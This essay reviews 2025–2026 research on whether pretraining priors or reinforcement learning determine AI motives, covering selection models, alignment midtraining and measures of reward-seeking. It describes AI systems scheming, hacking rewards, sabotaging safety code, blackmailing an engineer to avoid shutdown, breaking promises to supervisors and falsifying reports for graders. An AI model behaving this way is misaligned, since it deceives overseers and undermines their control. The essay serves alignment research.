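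Rare behaviour can still become common if it occurs often enough for reward to strengthen it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that on easy chess puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred, but on hard ones it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent before. This result may not extend to motives, because reward can separate correct moves from incorrect ones but may not separate motives that lead to the same behaviour.

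### Alice and Bob

To test their mathematics, Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model that mixes two separate policies. They gave each question in a set of multiple-choice science questions the label A or B, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-trained model, on 1,500 replies from two characters. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused to answer under label B, while Bob did the opposite. Each reply began with the character's name. After fine-tuning, the model replied as each character about half the time.

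The researchers then ran RL only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers whichever name the model used. The model came to reply almost every time as Alice, who refused to answer questions labelled B. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B, although the questions were identical. The original Gemma model scored about 0.65, so the model still had the ability to answer questions labelled B. Training on label B instead selected Bob and had the reverse effect.

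Since Alice's share of replies roughly doubled, accuracy under label A should have doubled too. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the shortfall to measuring accuracy on the model's most probable reply, which magnifies small imbalances in the original mixture. In preliminary runs that sampled replies at random, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

The effect did not require the labels or the names. In one variant, Alice answered science questions and refused reading-comprehension questions, Bob did the reverse, and the prompts had no labels. RL on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17% to 34% and cut accuracy on science questions from 37% to 0%. In another variant, the two policies reasoned in English or in Chinese instead of giving a name. RL under label B raised the share of Chinese reasoning under label A from 40% to 95%, although the reward never depended on language.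 The basic experiment also worked on three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

An experiment with years as labels tests starting odds more directly. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of three policies, with 80% of examples from one that answered questions up to 2024, 15% from one that answered up to 2025, and 5% from one that answered up to 2026. Each policy refused questions from later years. The researchers first ran RL on questions from 2025, for which the 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward. The 2025 policy, which started with better odds, rose to 81% of replies. This fits amplification, but it is weak evidence, because keeping the starting ratio of three to one between those two policies would have given 75%. Further RL on questions from 2026 then raised the 2026 policy to 96%, even though it had supplied only 5% of the fine-tuning examples.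 No policy in the mixture answered questions from 2027, and accuracy on those stayed at zero.

The setup is very artificial. Barzdukas and colleagues invented the policies, taught the model to tie each one to a label or a type of question, and usually had it announce which policy it was using. They found it difficult to remove all these simplifications at once. The experiments show that RL can select among ready-made policies in a language model, with drastic effects outside the training tasks, but not that pretraining leaves a model with policies as distinct as Alice and Bob. OpenAI found that later versions of a model from a single RL run sided more with what the grader wanted, which is some evidence that RL shifts the balance of motives in less contrived models.

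### Selection and priors

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, give a more general account of how reward and starting odds combine. They call any computation in a network that influences its actions a cognitive pattern. A motive is a pattern that predicts which actions will lead to a particular result and favours those actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. The outcome also depends on what they call implicit priors, which are all the other factors that make some patterns likelier than others. Pretraining is one source of these priors.

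They compare this to Bayesian inference. For the natural gradient version of the toy model, the comparison is exact. After *t* units of training,

pᵢ/pⱼ = (starting ratio of pᵢ to pⱼ) × exp((rᵢ − rⱼ) × t).

Equal rewards leave the prior ratio unchanged, but with enough training, any lasting difference in reward overwhelms it. In the simulations in *Physics of RL* (2026), more varied training tasks can also overcome a low prior, at least for reward-seeking.

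Mallen and Shlegeris apply their account to a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. They describe three kinds of agent that could earn the maximum reward. A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely tied to having its behaviour reinforced. A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as paperclips, and seeks high reward in training to gain influence later. A kludge has several narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that happen to produce the highest-scoring behaviour together.

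If the reward is flawed, an agent that only wants to do what its developers intended won't get the most reward. For example, when a test contains a mistake, the agent writes the correct program and loses a point. This makes training less likely to produce the intended motive, but doesn't rule it out. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to go far enough to produce optimal behaviour. Many current models probably finish RL without trying some of the cheats that would have earned them more reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what pretraining gave them.

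The intended motive might also have a strong prior. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a written description of the desired behaviour, together with pretraining on human text or natural abstractions, could make that motive especially salient to the model. An existing concept could matter most here. But they also list priors that could favour rival motives. Reward-seeking and scheming are general motives that work in every task, so a network might need fewer parameters to represent them than to represent a long list of special rules. Mallen and Shlegeris also expect imitation to have less influence as developers do more RL.

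Reward can sometimes change an agent's beliefs instead of its motives. If an agent that wants to follow its developers' wishes loses points for refusing to exploit a faulty test, it may keep that motive and come to believe that the developers want the exploit. Unlike an agent that wants to cheat, it might stop once someone convinced it that the developers didn't want the exploit. Geodesic's model can't represent this difference, because each motive in the model always leads to the same mix of actions in a given setting.

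Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their account would be of little use if motives were very path-dependent. For example, training might penalize an agent's early attempts at some cheat, and the agent might then never try a subtler version that would have worked. Predicting such an agent's final motives would require knowing the whole history of its training, not just which motives earn the most reward.

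A commenter raised the more basic objection that the account leaves out reflection, which the commenter expected to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. Mallen later agreed that it might be the dominant one. Soares had made a similar objection to Turner's proposal. If they are right, the odds when RL ends don't settle an AI's motives, because reflection may still change them.

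Another commenter thought that the first dangerous systems would be far from optimal, so researchers would learn more by studying the priors than by asking which motives are fittest. They also pointed out that developers now shape motives largely through text, by training models on written principles or on documents about the models. This training can happen during or after RL, so it doesn't fit neatly under either reward or priors. Mallen replied that selection doesn't have to work through reward and that the account could cover such methods, though the selection process might be complicated. Including them makes the account broader but harder to test, because almost any influence on a model can then count as selection or as a prior.

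### When does a concept become a motive?

A model may represent a concept without ever acting on it. To predict the next line of a crime novel, a model needs some representation of murderous intent, but that representation isn't a motive on a programming task unless it sometimes influences the code. A motive's starting odds therefore depend on the setting, and might be 5% in one kind of task and practically zero in another.

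During RL, a model explores different reasons for acting as well as different actions, and reward can only strengthen the motives that appear. The softmax never gives a motive a probability of exactly zero, so in theory reward could eventually strengthen all of them. In practice, a motive with odds of one in a million has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 attempts. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (Riché, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to argue for a neglected kind of intervention.

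Riché and colleagues argue that developers could influence which motives come up without preventing the model from earning high rewards. RL would then put less pressure on the model to undo the intervention than if the intervention blocked a high-reward action. As evidence that motives matter separately from actions, they cite a result in which training on correct solutions still made a model cheat more, because the reasoning behind some of those solutions included thoughts about cheating. They concede that no existing experiment cleanly separates the effect of exploring motives from that of exploring actions. A model's stated reasons may also have little to do with what drives its behaviour, in which case changing what it says about itself would not help.

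Developers can raise the odds that a concept motivates a model by prompting the model to act on it, or by training the model to imitate examples of someone who does, as in Turner's story. Training on documents can also raise these odds, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the documents' effects weaken during posttraining but persist.

However, a concept may be able to become a motive during RL even if it had no chance of driving the model's behaviour at the start. In Geodesic's basic model, the reward for an attempt strengthens only the motive that produced it, so a motive that never produces an attempt gains nothing. In the two-feature robot described earlier, neither feature influenced behaviour at first, but the first reward for approaching a diamond still strengthened the diamond feature because that feature was active at the time. If language models learn this way, a concept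 only has to be active when the reward arrives. RL could then increase the influence of the honesty concept in a model that never acts from honesty, along with the influence of every proxy that was active at the same time.

Real networks may fall somewhere in between. Geodesic suggests that several motives could contribute to the same action, each gaining influence to the extent that it made a rewarded action more likely. Under this account, a motive that occasionally led the model to misbehave in training would contribute slightly less to the rewarded actions, and might end up with less influence than a sincere one that had started with much lower odds.

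Geodesic Research proposes testing how starting odds work in language models by fine-tuning a model so that some fraction of its attempts show a harmless trait that reward ignores, such as calling bugs in code "goblins". Researchers would then run RL and measure how the trait's final share depends on its initial one. If amplification is right, a trait present in most attempts should take over and a rarer one should fade. Under the natural gradient version, both should roughly keep their initial shares. In May 2026, Geodesic wrote that it believed nobody had yet seriously tested how far a good starting point protects a model during RL. It was beginning to test this on large open models by varying their midtraining and early fine-tuning, then applying the same kind of RL on agent tasks that developers use in production.

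## Do changes to pretraining still shape goals after reinforcement learning?

In Geodesic's toy model, small differences in a model's motives before RL can determine which one dominates afterward. Developers can try to create such differences by adding documents to the text a model learns to predict. Several groups tested this approach in 2026, and their results conflict.

The experiments also differ in what they change. Documents can teach a model facts about how AIs behave, or they can make it more likely to act on some motive when RL begins. Developers can also keep the documents the same and change what they reward. It is hard to tell the two effects of documents apart using only a model's answers.

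### Documents about well-behaved AI

The AIs in novels, films and safety research often deceive people or resist being shut down. A model that learns to expect this of AIs might behave the same way once a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* calls this self-fulfilling misalignment and tests for it by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI chooses the aligned action in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's.

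The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which a model picks the worse action. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated thousands of synthetic documents about similar situations, but they generated none for the rest.

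| Training data | Score on questions with matching documents | Score on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the improvement carried over to questions without matching documents. But random guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary model may have had little preference to begin with. The questions also all share a simple format, and a base model answering them is predicting what a character called "an AI assistant" would do. *Alignment Pretraining* therefore shows that the documents changed the model's expectations about that character, which may or may not amount to changing the model's own motives.

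Most of the benefit came from the last tenth of training. Some versions were trained on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens after midtraining. After posttraining, the version trained on the documents throughout scored 13.2%, and the version trained on them only in the extra stage scored 15.2% with about a tenth as much synthetic text.

When a prompt asked the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with aligned documents scored 9% and the ordinary model 34%. The gap was 36 points before posttraining and 25 after. This posttraining consisted of supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. It included no RL on tasks, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would persist after such RL.

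### The same documents before reinforcement learning

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test that included RL. The researchers started with an ordinary pretrained model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Geodesic's documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens), trained a second on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs, and gave a third no extra documents. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or exaggerate the effect of the documents.

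They tested the three models in increasingly unfamiliar settings. On Geodesic's own multiple-choice questions, the model with aligned documents did best and the one with misaligned documents did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and even smaller on the questions without matching documents.

The models then took seven tests of their written replies. One used real ChatGPT conversations that tend to lead models to deceive users. Another measured compliance with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and a third gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it. The model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The first behaved better on the blackmail test, but the second did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On every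 test, both did at least as well as the model trained without extra documents.

In the last tests, the models acted as agents. Some of these tests were programming problems that a model can pass only by cheating. The three models' average results across the tests did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment failures more salient to a model, so that it learns good behaviour from RL more efficiently. Scores on all the reply tests except blackmail improved during RL, even though none of the rewards were for safety. Similarly, the model trained with misaligned documents in *Alignment Pretraining* scored better than the ordinary one after posttraining. But the documents may instead have taught the models to recognize alignment tests, a possibility OpenAI says future work should control for. Researchers could also test the salience idea with documents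 that discuss alignment failures without showing what any AI chose.

### Documents about one particular AI

Anthropic got more encouraging results from documents about the character it wants its own model, Claude, to have. In one of its tests, a model reads emails revealing that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the blackmail mainly to pretraining. At the time of Claude 4, most of Anthropic's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think that when the model acted as an agent instead, it treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

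To change these expectations, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. They added fictional stories about AIs behaving well, many of which described difficult conversations, and included the characters' reasons as well as their actions. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents were not about blackmail.

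Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether the effect survives RL. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had learned from the constitution documents, and gave them all RL on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. The documents changed both what the models knew and how they tended to act, but the reward here favoured the same behaviour as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its RL tasks reward cheating. Geodesic Research also points out that the experiment did not include RL that works against the documents.

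The documents also seem to have changed the models' knowledge more than their motives. Models that recalled more of the constitution blackmailed less, which suggests they had done more than memorize it. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished model.

Supervised training gives clearer evidence that the reasons behind an action matter. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI passes up an opportunity to misbehave, but this only reduced misbehaviour in similar tests from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its decision in terms of its values, the rate fell to 3%. The AI resisted temptation in both sets, so the added reasoning made the difference. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user rather than the AI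 faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, worked as well as the examples with explanations.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. Some of this success is limited to scenarios like those in the test. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on such scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A later study on Anthropic's research blog describes agents altering records and hiding a change to code.

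### What could explain the difference?

The type of document can't explain why OpenAI's results differ from Geodesic's, because both experiments used the same collection of documents. The timing and amount probably don't explain it either. Geodesic found that about 500 million tokens near the end of training were enough, and OpenAI used 340 million at a similar point, though a larger model may need more.

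Model size may matter, but not in a simple way. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young et al., 2026) tested a different kind of midtraining on three models from one family. The method worked with 120 billion parameters, was not consistently effective with 30 billion, and gave mixed results with 550 billion. The researchers had chosen their settings for the 120-billion-parameter model, so the differences may be due more to those settings than to size. More documents did not always help either. Results were best with 300 million tokens and worse with 1.8 billion.

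A better explanation is how closely the tests resemble the documents. OpenAI's results agree with Geodesic's on the multiple-choice questions. They differ only on tests of models acting as agents, which Geodesic didn't run because its models were too weak. The effect in the smaller models might also have been missing from realistic tasks even before RL, in which case RL did not have to erase it.

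However, RL does seem to make some difference. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) compares it with supervised fine-tuning on the same task. The models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. A model's motive could be to follow a charter, whose rules concern a crew's skills and how much work it has already had, or to choose the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers that follow the charter, then gave it voyages on which both motives led to the same choice, so these voyages could strengthen either one.

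The researchers then tested the model on voyages where the two motives led to different choices. After supervised fine-tuning, it followed the charter 34 points more often than a model midtrained on unrelated text. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and still chose the cheapest crew. So the model had learned the charter from the documents, but after RL the documents had little influence on what it did.

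This does not necessarily contradict the toy model, in which equal rewards favour whichever motive starts out more likely. Choosing the cheapest crew is an obvious thing to do and may have been the more likely motive even after midtraining. In that case, the documents would have raised the odds of the charter motive, but not enough to overtake it.

Anthropic's success might have come from its documents, its reward or both. Its stories showed characters making decisions, and Baines and colleagues found that such examples help. They used a charter for dispatchers with seven clauses, two of which never affected the right answer during fine-tuning. Midtraining on the whole charter raised one model's compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53%. The improvement was smaller when the researchers replaced documents that showed dispatchers applying the two clauses with documents that only described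 them. Training a model on Anthropic's documents and then running OpenAI's mathematics and programming RL would show how much depended on the reward, but no published experiment has done this.

### When later training works against the documents

The crew experiment also shows how easily later training can override midtraining. When none of the fine-tuning examples conflicted with the charter, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter on 90% of the test voyages. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones where the right answer was the cheapest crew, even though the charter favoured another. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, but it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to it would not have noticed the change.

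The reverse also happened. A model midtrained to minimize cost chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favoured the charter. So trainers can correct a bad starting point with a few good examples if they can identify the right answer, which is harder for goals such as honesty. Baines and colleagues used supervised examples here and usually trained only one model per condition.

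In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger tested a more thorough preparation against RL that rewarded the opposite behaviour. They wrote constitutions with five rules, including one against helping people cause serious harm. They taught these to gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, using documents, supervised examples and RL in which another model graded compliance. The preparation therefore changed the model's knowledge and motives, as well as the rewards it had already received. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems.

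| | Harmful answers after 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No constitution training | 82% | about the same as with it |
| Constitution training | 60% | about the same as without it |
| Constitution training, with compliance still rewarded on some other prompts | lower than without that reward | 65% |

The constitution slowed this learning but did not prevent it, much as a head start in the toy model delays a better-rewarded motive. But training on a constitution without the rule against harm slowed the learning about as much, so the delay did not come from that rule in particular.

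The constitution did change how the models justified their answers. In 92% of the harmful ones, the constitution-trained models argued in their reasoning that their rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way in only 34% of cases after the same RL. The constitution-trained models still represented the rule but had learned to reason around it, and Khursheed and colleagues could not restore the refusals by reminding them of their constitution.

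Some benefits did last. The original model lied more after this RL, but the constitution-trained models lied hardly any more than before. In a separate experiment, RL rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The constitution-trained models learned to cheat on those tasks, but they still cheated less than the original on short writing tasks whose prompts revealed a flaw in the grading. RL seems to have overridden the constitution mainly in situations similar to those where it had rewarded breaking the rules.

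O'Brien, a founder of Geodesic, reports that alignment pretraining also did not reduce emergent misalignment when the team fine-tuned models on risky medical, financial and sports advice. The bad advice evidently still brought out a bad character, even though pretraining had changed what the models expected of AIs. Geodesic Research now describes alignment pretraining as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through the posttraining used in real products. It has moved from full pretraining to midtraining, which takes little enough compute to try on larger models.

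O'Brien and colleagues used midtraining to try to confine bad behaviour to a special mode instead of preventing it. They invented a word for the mode and wrote documents saying that AIs may behave badly in it but behave normally outside it. They then trained models on risky advice with a prompt saying that the mode was on, and tested them without mentioning it. The models gave risky advice in 21% of answers, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but not the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the figures were 17% and 41%.

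This also worked in some RL runs. When the researchers rewarded only harmful advice, models trained on documents about a wide mix of bad behaviour remained well behaved outside the mode in every run. Each narrower set of documents failed in at least one run. When the reward also depended on following detailed formatting instructions, simply telling the model in its training prompts to give harmful advice worked better.

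The boundary between the modes was also weak. Saying that the assistant was in "quarantine mode", without using the invented word, raised risky advice from 21% to 51%. Documents in which the mode only made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge also reduced misalignment after supervised fine-tuning, though by less. Like OpenAI's results with misaligned documents, this suggests that part of the effect doesn't depend on the behaviour the documents recommend.

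Jose and Stastny (2026) propose in *Shallow Beliefs* that documents can create new associations between ideas more easily than break old ones. They trained a model on about 19,000 documents saying that AIs that exploit flaws in their tests also tend to judge actions by their consequences. They then used RL to teach the model to exploit such flaws. Afterwards, it gave consequence-based answers to ethical questions much more often, although neither the documents nor RL had this effect alone. But documents presenting the exploits as acceptable did not stop the same RL from making a model broadly misaligned, even though the model said it agreed with the documents.

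If this is right, how much documents help depends on what pretraining has already taught. It may be fairly easy to connect Claude's name to a list of values, because few earlier associations conflict with them. It would be harder to teach a model that cheating is no evidence about a person's character, since much of what people write implies that it is. Jose and Stastny tested only one model and used far less text than pretraining does, so larger quantities might still break old associations.

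### Changing the reward instead

Developers can also leave pretraining as it is and reward the behaviour they want. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with difficult conversations about subjects such as health, law and engineering. A grader scored the replies for fifteen traits, including truthfulness, willingness to accept correction, and caution about serious risks. A comparison model got the same amount of RL using only the usual data.

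The model with the new rewards did better on 44 of 53 alignment and safety tests that the researchers had not trained it on, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

A control experiment shows that the reward mattered more than the ethical problems in the training conversations. The researchers used RL to train another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven.

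Rewards in one subject also affected behaviour in others. When the 5% consisted only of health conversations, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible programming problems, its score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%. One would expect this if pretraining and earlier posttraining had already given the model broad concepts such as honesty, and rewards for good medical answers strengthened their influence across subjects. The pattern resembles emergent misalignment in reverse. But the researchers did not look for those concepts inside the network, and a motive to satisfy careful graders could also spread from health to programming.

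Two other explanations account for only part of the improvement. One is that the model refused more requests, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused. The other is that it might have learned to recognize tests, which would help less on material from real users. It improved on 14 of 16 tests drawn from such material, though by an average of only 3.6 points.

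The new rewards may also have made good behaviour harder to undo. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Its average score on three general tests of alignment fell by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through this RL. But the second model had no RL at all at this stage, so long RL on ordinary tasks might have provided the same protection.

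## What if the model also has concepts of reward, graders and its own training?

Human text includes RL textbooks, papers on how graders go wrong and advice on passing automated tests, so a model pretrained on it can represent "whatever scores well" as easily as intended concepts like "diamond" or "honest". A goal of scoring well is harder to rule out than a goal of finding glitter. Trainers can expose a robot that pursues glitter by showing it dull diamonds, but a reward-seeking robot tries to choose the highest-scoring action in any scene they score.

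### Why Turner expected reward to be a weak goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued against the common assumption that RL produces agents that want reward. In Turner's view, reward is a signal that changes an agent's weights, and the agent need not represent or value it. One example, which Betley (2026) quotes in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, is a robot with a rule like "if there is trash in front of me, grab it". When grabbing trash leads to reward, the update strengthens that rule. The rule is about trash, and the update works the same way whether or not the robot has a concept of reward.

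Turner did expect agents to care about reward a little. The agent at the end of the diamond story has a weak desire for a high number in the old reward register, active mainly in situations where reward used to be easy to get. Its desire for human approval is also weak, because approval rarely caused the rewards in the story, so the agent seldom thought about approval just before earning a reward.

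The reward motive stays weak because it develops late. The robot learns to approach diamonds before it has any model of its own training, so updates at that stage have no internal signal for "this will earn a reward" to strengthen. By the time the robot has one, its diamond motive already earns most of the available reward, which leaves little to learn from. Turner also expected the robot's "diamond" concept to be more active than its "reward" concept when it is looking at a diamond.

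The two-feature robot from earlier shows why this order matters if we add a third feature, *q*, which is active when the robot predicts that approaching something will earn a reward. In Turner's order, *q* is zero during the first rewards, so its weight stays at zero. Suppose instead that the robot can already predict its rewards, with *d* = 2 and *q* = 3 for a diamond. One reward makes the weights on *d* and *q* 2 and 3. A fake that the robot expects the sensor to accept (*d* = 0, *q* = 3) then scores 3 × 3 = 9, while a real diamond that it expects to earn nothing (*d* = 2, *q* = 0) scores 2 × 2 = 4.

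Penalties for approaching chandeliers would not help here. The robot correctly predicts that chandeliers earn no reward, so *q* is zero and the weight on *q* doesn't change. Contrast cases work against shininess because shininess sometimes predicts reward wrongly, while *q* is wrong only when the robot misjudges its trainers. If *q* were only 1 for a diamond, though, the same fake would score 1 and the real diamond would still score 4. So an early concept of reward is dangerous in this example only if it is highly active.

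### The order in language models

A language model has read about RL before it receives any reward. For reward to become a likely goal, the model also has to connect what it has read to its own situation, and its concept of a grader has to be active while it chooses what to do. Turner pointed out that an agent can't learn during pretraining how its decisions affect its own training, because nothing it computes then changes the data it sees next. But a language model can read about how developers train language models, and many RL tasks contain obvious clues such as a folder of tests.

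*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents evidence that models do make the connection. The models tested were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run aimed at improving its abilities, without safety training. In one transcript, a user asks for an odd number, but metadata reveals a grader that rewards even ones, and the model decides to ignore the user. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two of these versions reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%.

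Bronson Schoen, who works on scheming at Apollo, adds that models often don't seem to have a human authority in mind. In agentic programming tasks, they reason about a literal "grader" and search for it.

A model can also reason about graders without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. They also cite its finding that, in Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish environments that were easier to cheat in from harder ones. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model was using that representation. Both the distinction between environments and the unwritten reasoning about graders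 grew during RL. Pretraining may have supplied the basic idea of a grader, but reward seems to have developed it much further.

Turner's argument has another weak point when applied to language models. Developers keep giving these models new tasks that they often fail, so there is still plenty of room for a motive that forms late in training to increase the model's reward.

### Documents that come before the reward

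Researchers can test whether knowledge of graders matters by adding it to a model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a team at Anthropic trained a model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, the networks that stand in for human raters during RL. One invented bias was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit some of the biases, and it began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents.

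Separate habits would not have produced this result, because training never favoured the remaining behaviours. The model seems more likely to have a general motive to do what reward models score highly, and to have learned the details from the documents. The team built this model deliberately, to practise finding hidden goals, so the experiment shows that documents and training can combine in this way, but not how often they do so by accident.

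*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025), also from Anthropic, used a setup closer to ordinary training. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents about ways to reward hack (earn reward by cheating) on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so that its tests appear to pass. They then trained the model with RL on some of Anthropic's own programming environments where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and at the same point in training it began to behave worse in unrelated tests. When given code for safety research to work on, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

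The wider misbehaviour depended on how the model understood the cheating. Inoculation prompting, which here meant stating in the RL prompts that cheating was acceptable, reduced the other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny's documents with a similar message had no such effect, so it may matter that the prompt is in the model's context when it receives the reward.

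The sabotage isn't good evidence of reward-seeking, because the model got no reward for sabotaging safety research. The toxic persona that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o suggests another explanation, that rewarding a model for cheating makes it act like the kind of character who cheats. To find out whether a model seeks reward, researchers have to change what it expects the grader to reward.

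### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This excludes narrower kinds of cheating, such as a learned habit of marking difficult tests as "skip", which could earn reward without the model representing its grader.

The obvious experiment is to tell the model in a prompt that the grader and the user want different things, but models can recognize this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

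Højmark and colleagues therefore put the information into training documents, such as invented news articles, memos and style guides. One copy of a model might train on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops, while another copy would train on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens, then wrote code for tasks that didn't state these preferences. The documents described what the grader rewarded and what users preferred, but not how AIs responded, so a copy could not imitate an AI in the text.

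The measure compares how often the two copies use comprehensions:

gap = log-odds(comprehensions, if the grader wants them and users don't) − log-odds(comprehensions, if users want them and the grader doesn't).

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to mention both parties because of a problem in the preliminary experiments. When a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read only that EU law required comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must support the law and started using comprehensions. A model that wants to help users could similarly assume that users share the grader's taste.

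To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for two versions, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Training had moved this version towards users, but not enough to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader.

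The main experiment used four versions of o3, from early to late in its RL run. The researchers trained 36 copies of each version, covering three choices of programming style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and some fictional EU laws. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more, whichever party it was paired with. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the preference between them changed much less. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

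Following a grader's preference about loops is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test, this time on honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
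|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the two parties' wishes changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. The late version already broke the promise almost as often before it read any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader valued honesty. The gap was also small in the early version and large in the late one on a second test, in which a model can succeed only by falsifying a report to regulators.

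The researchers examined several other explanations, such as later versions being better at absorbing documents, and found none that accounted for the results. Better absorption should also have widened the gaps between the other parties. It is harder to rule out that a model might treat the grader's behaviour as better evidence of what OpenAI wants than anything its leaders say, just as employees may learn more about a company's priorities from its bonuses than from its mission statement. Such a model would still side with the grader against stated instructions, but its motive would be a mistaken version of the intended one. The measure also can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

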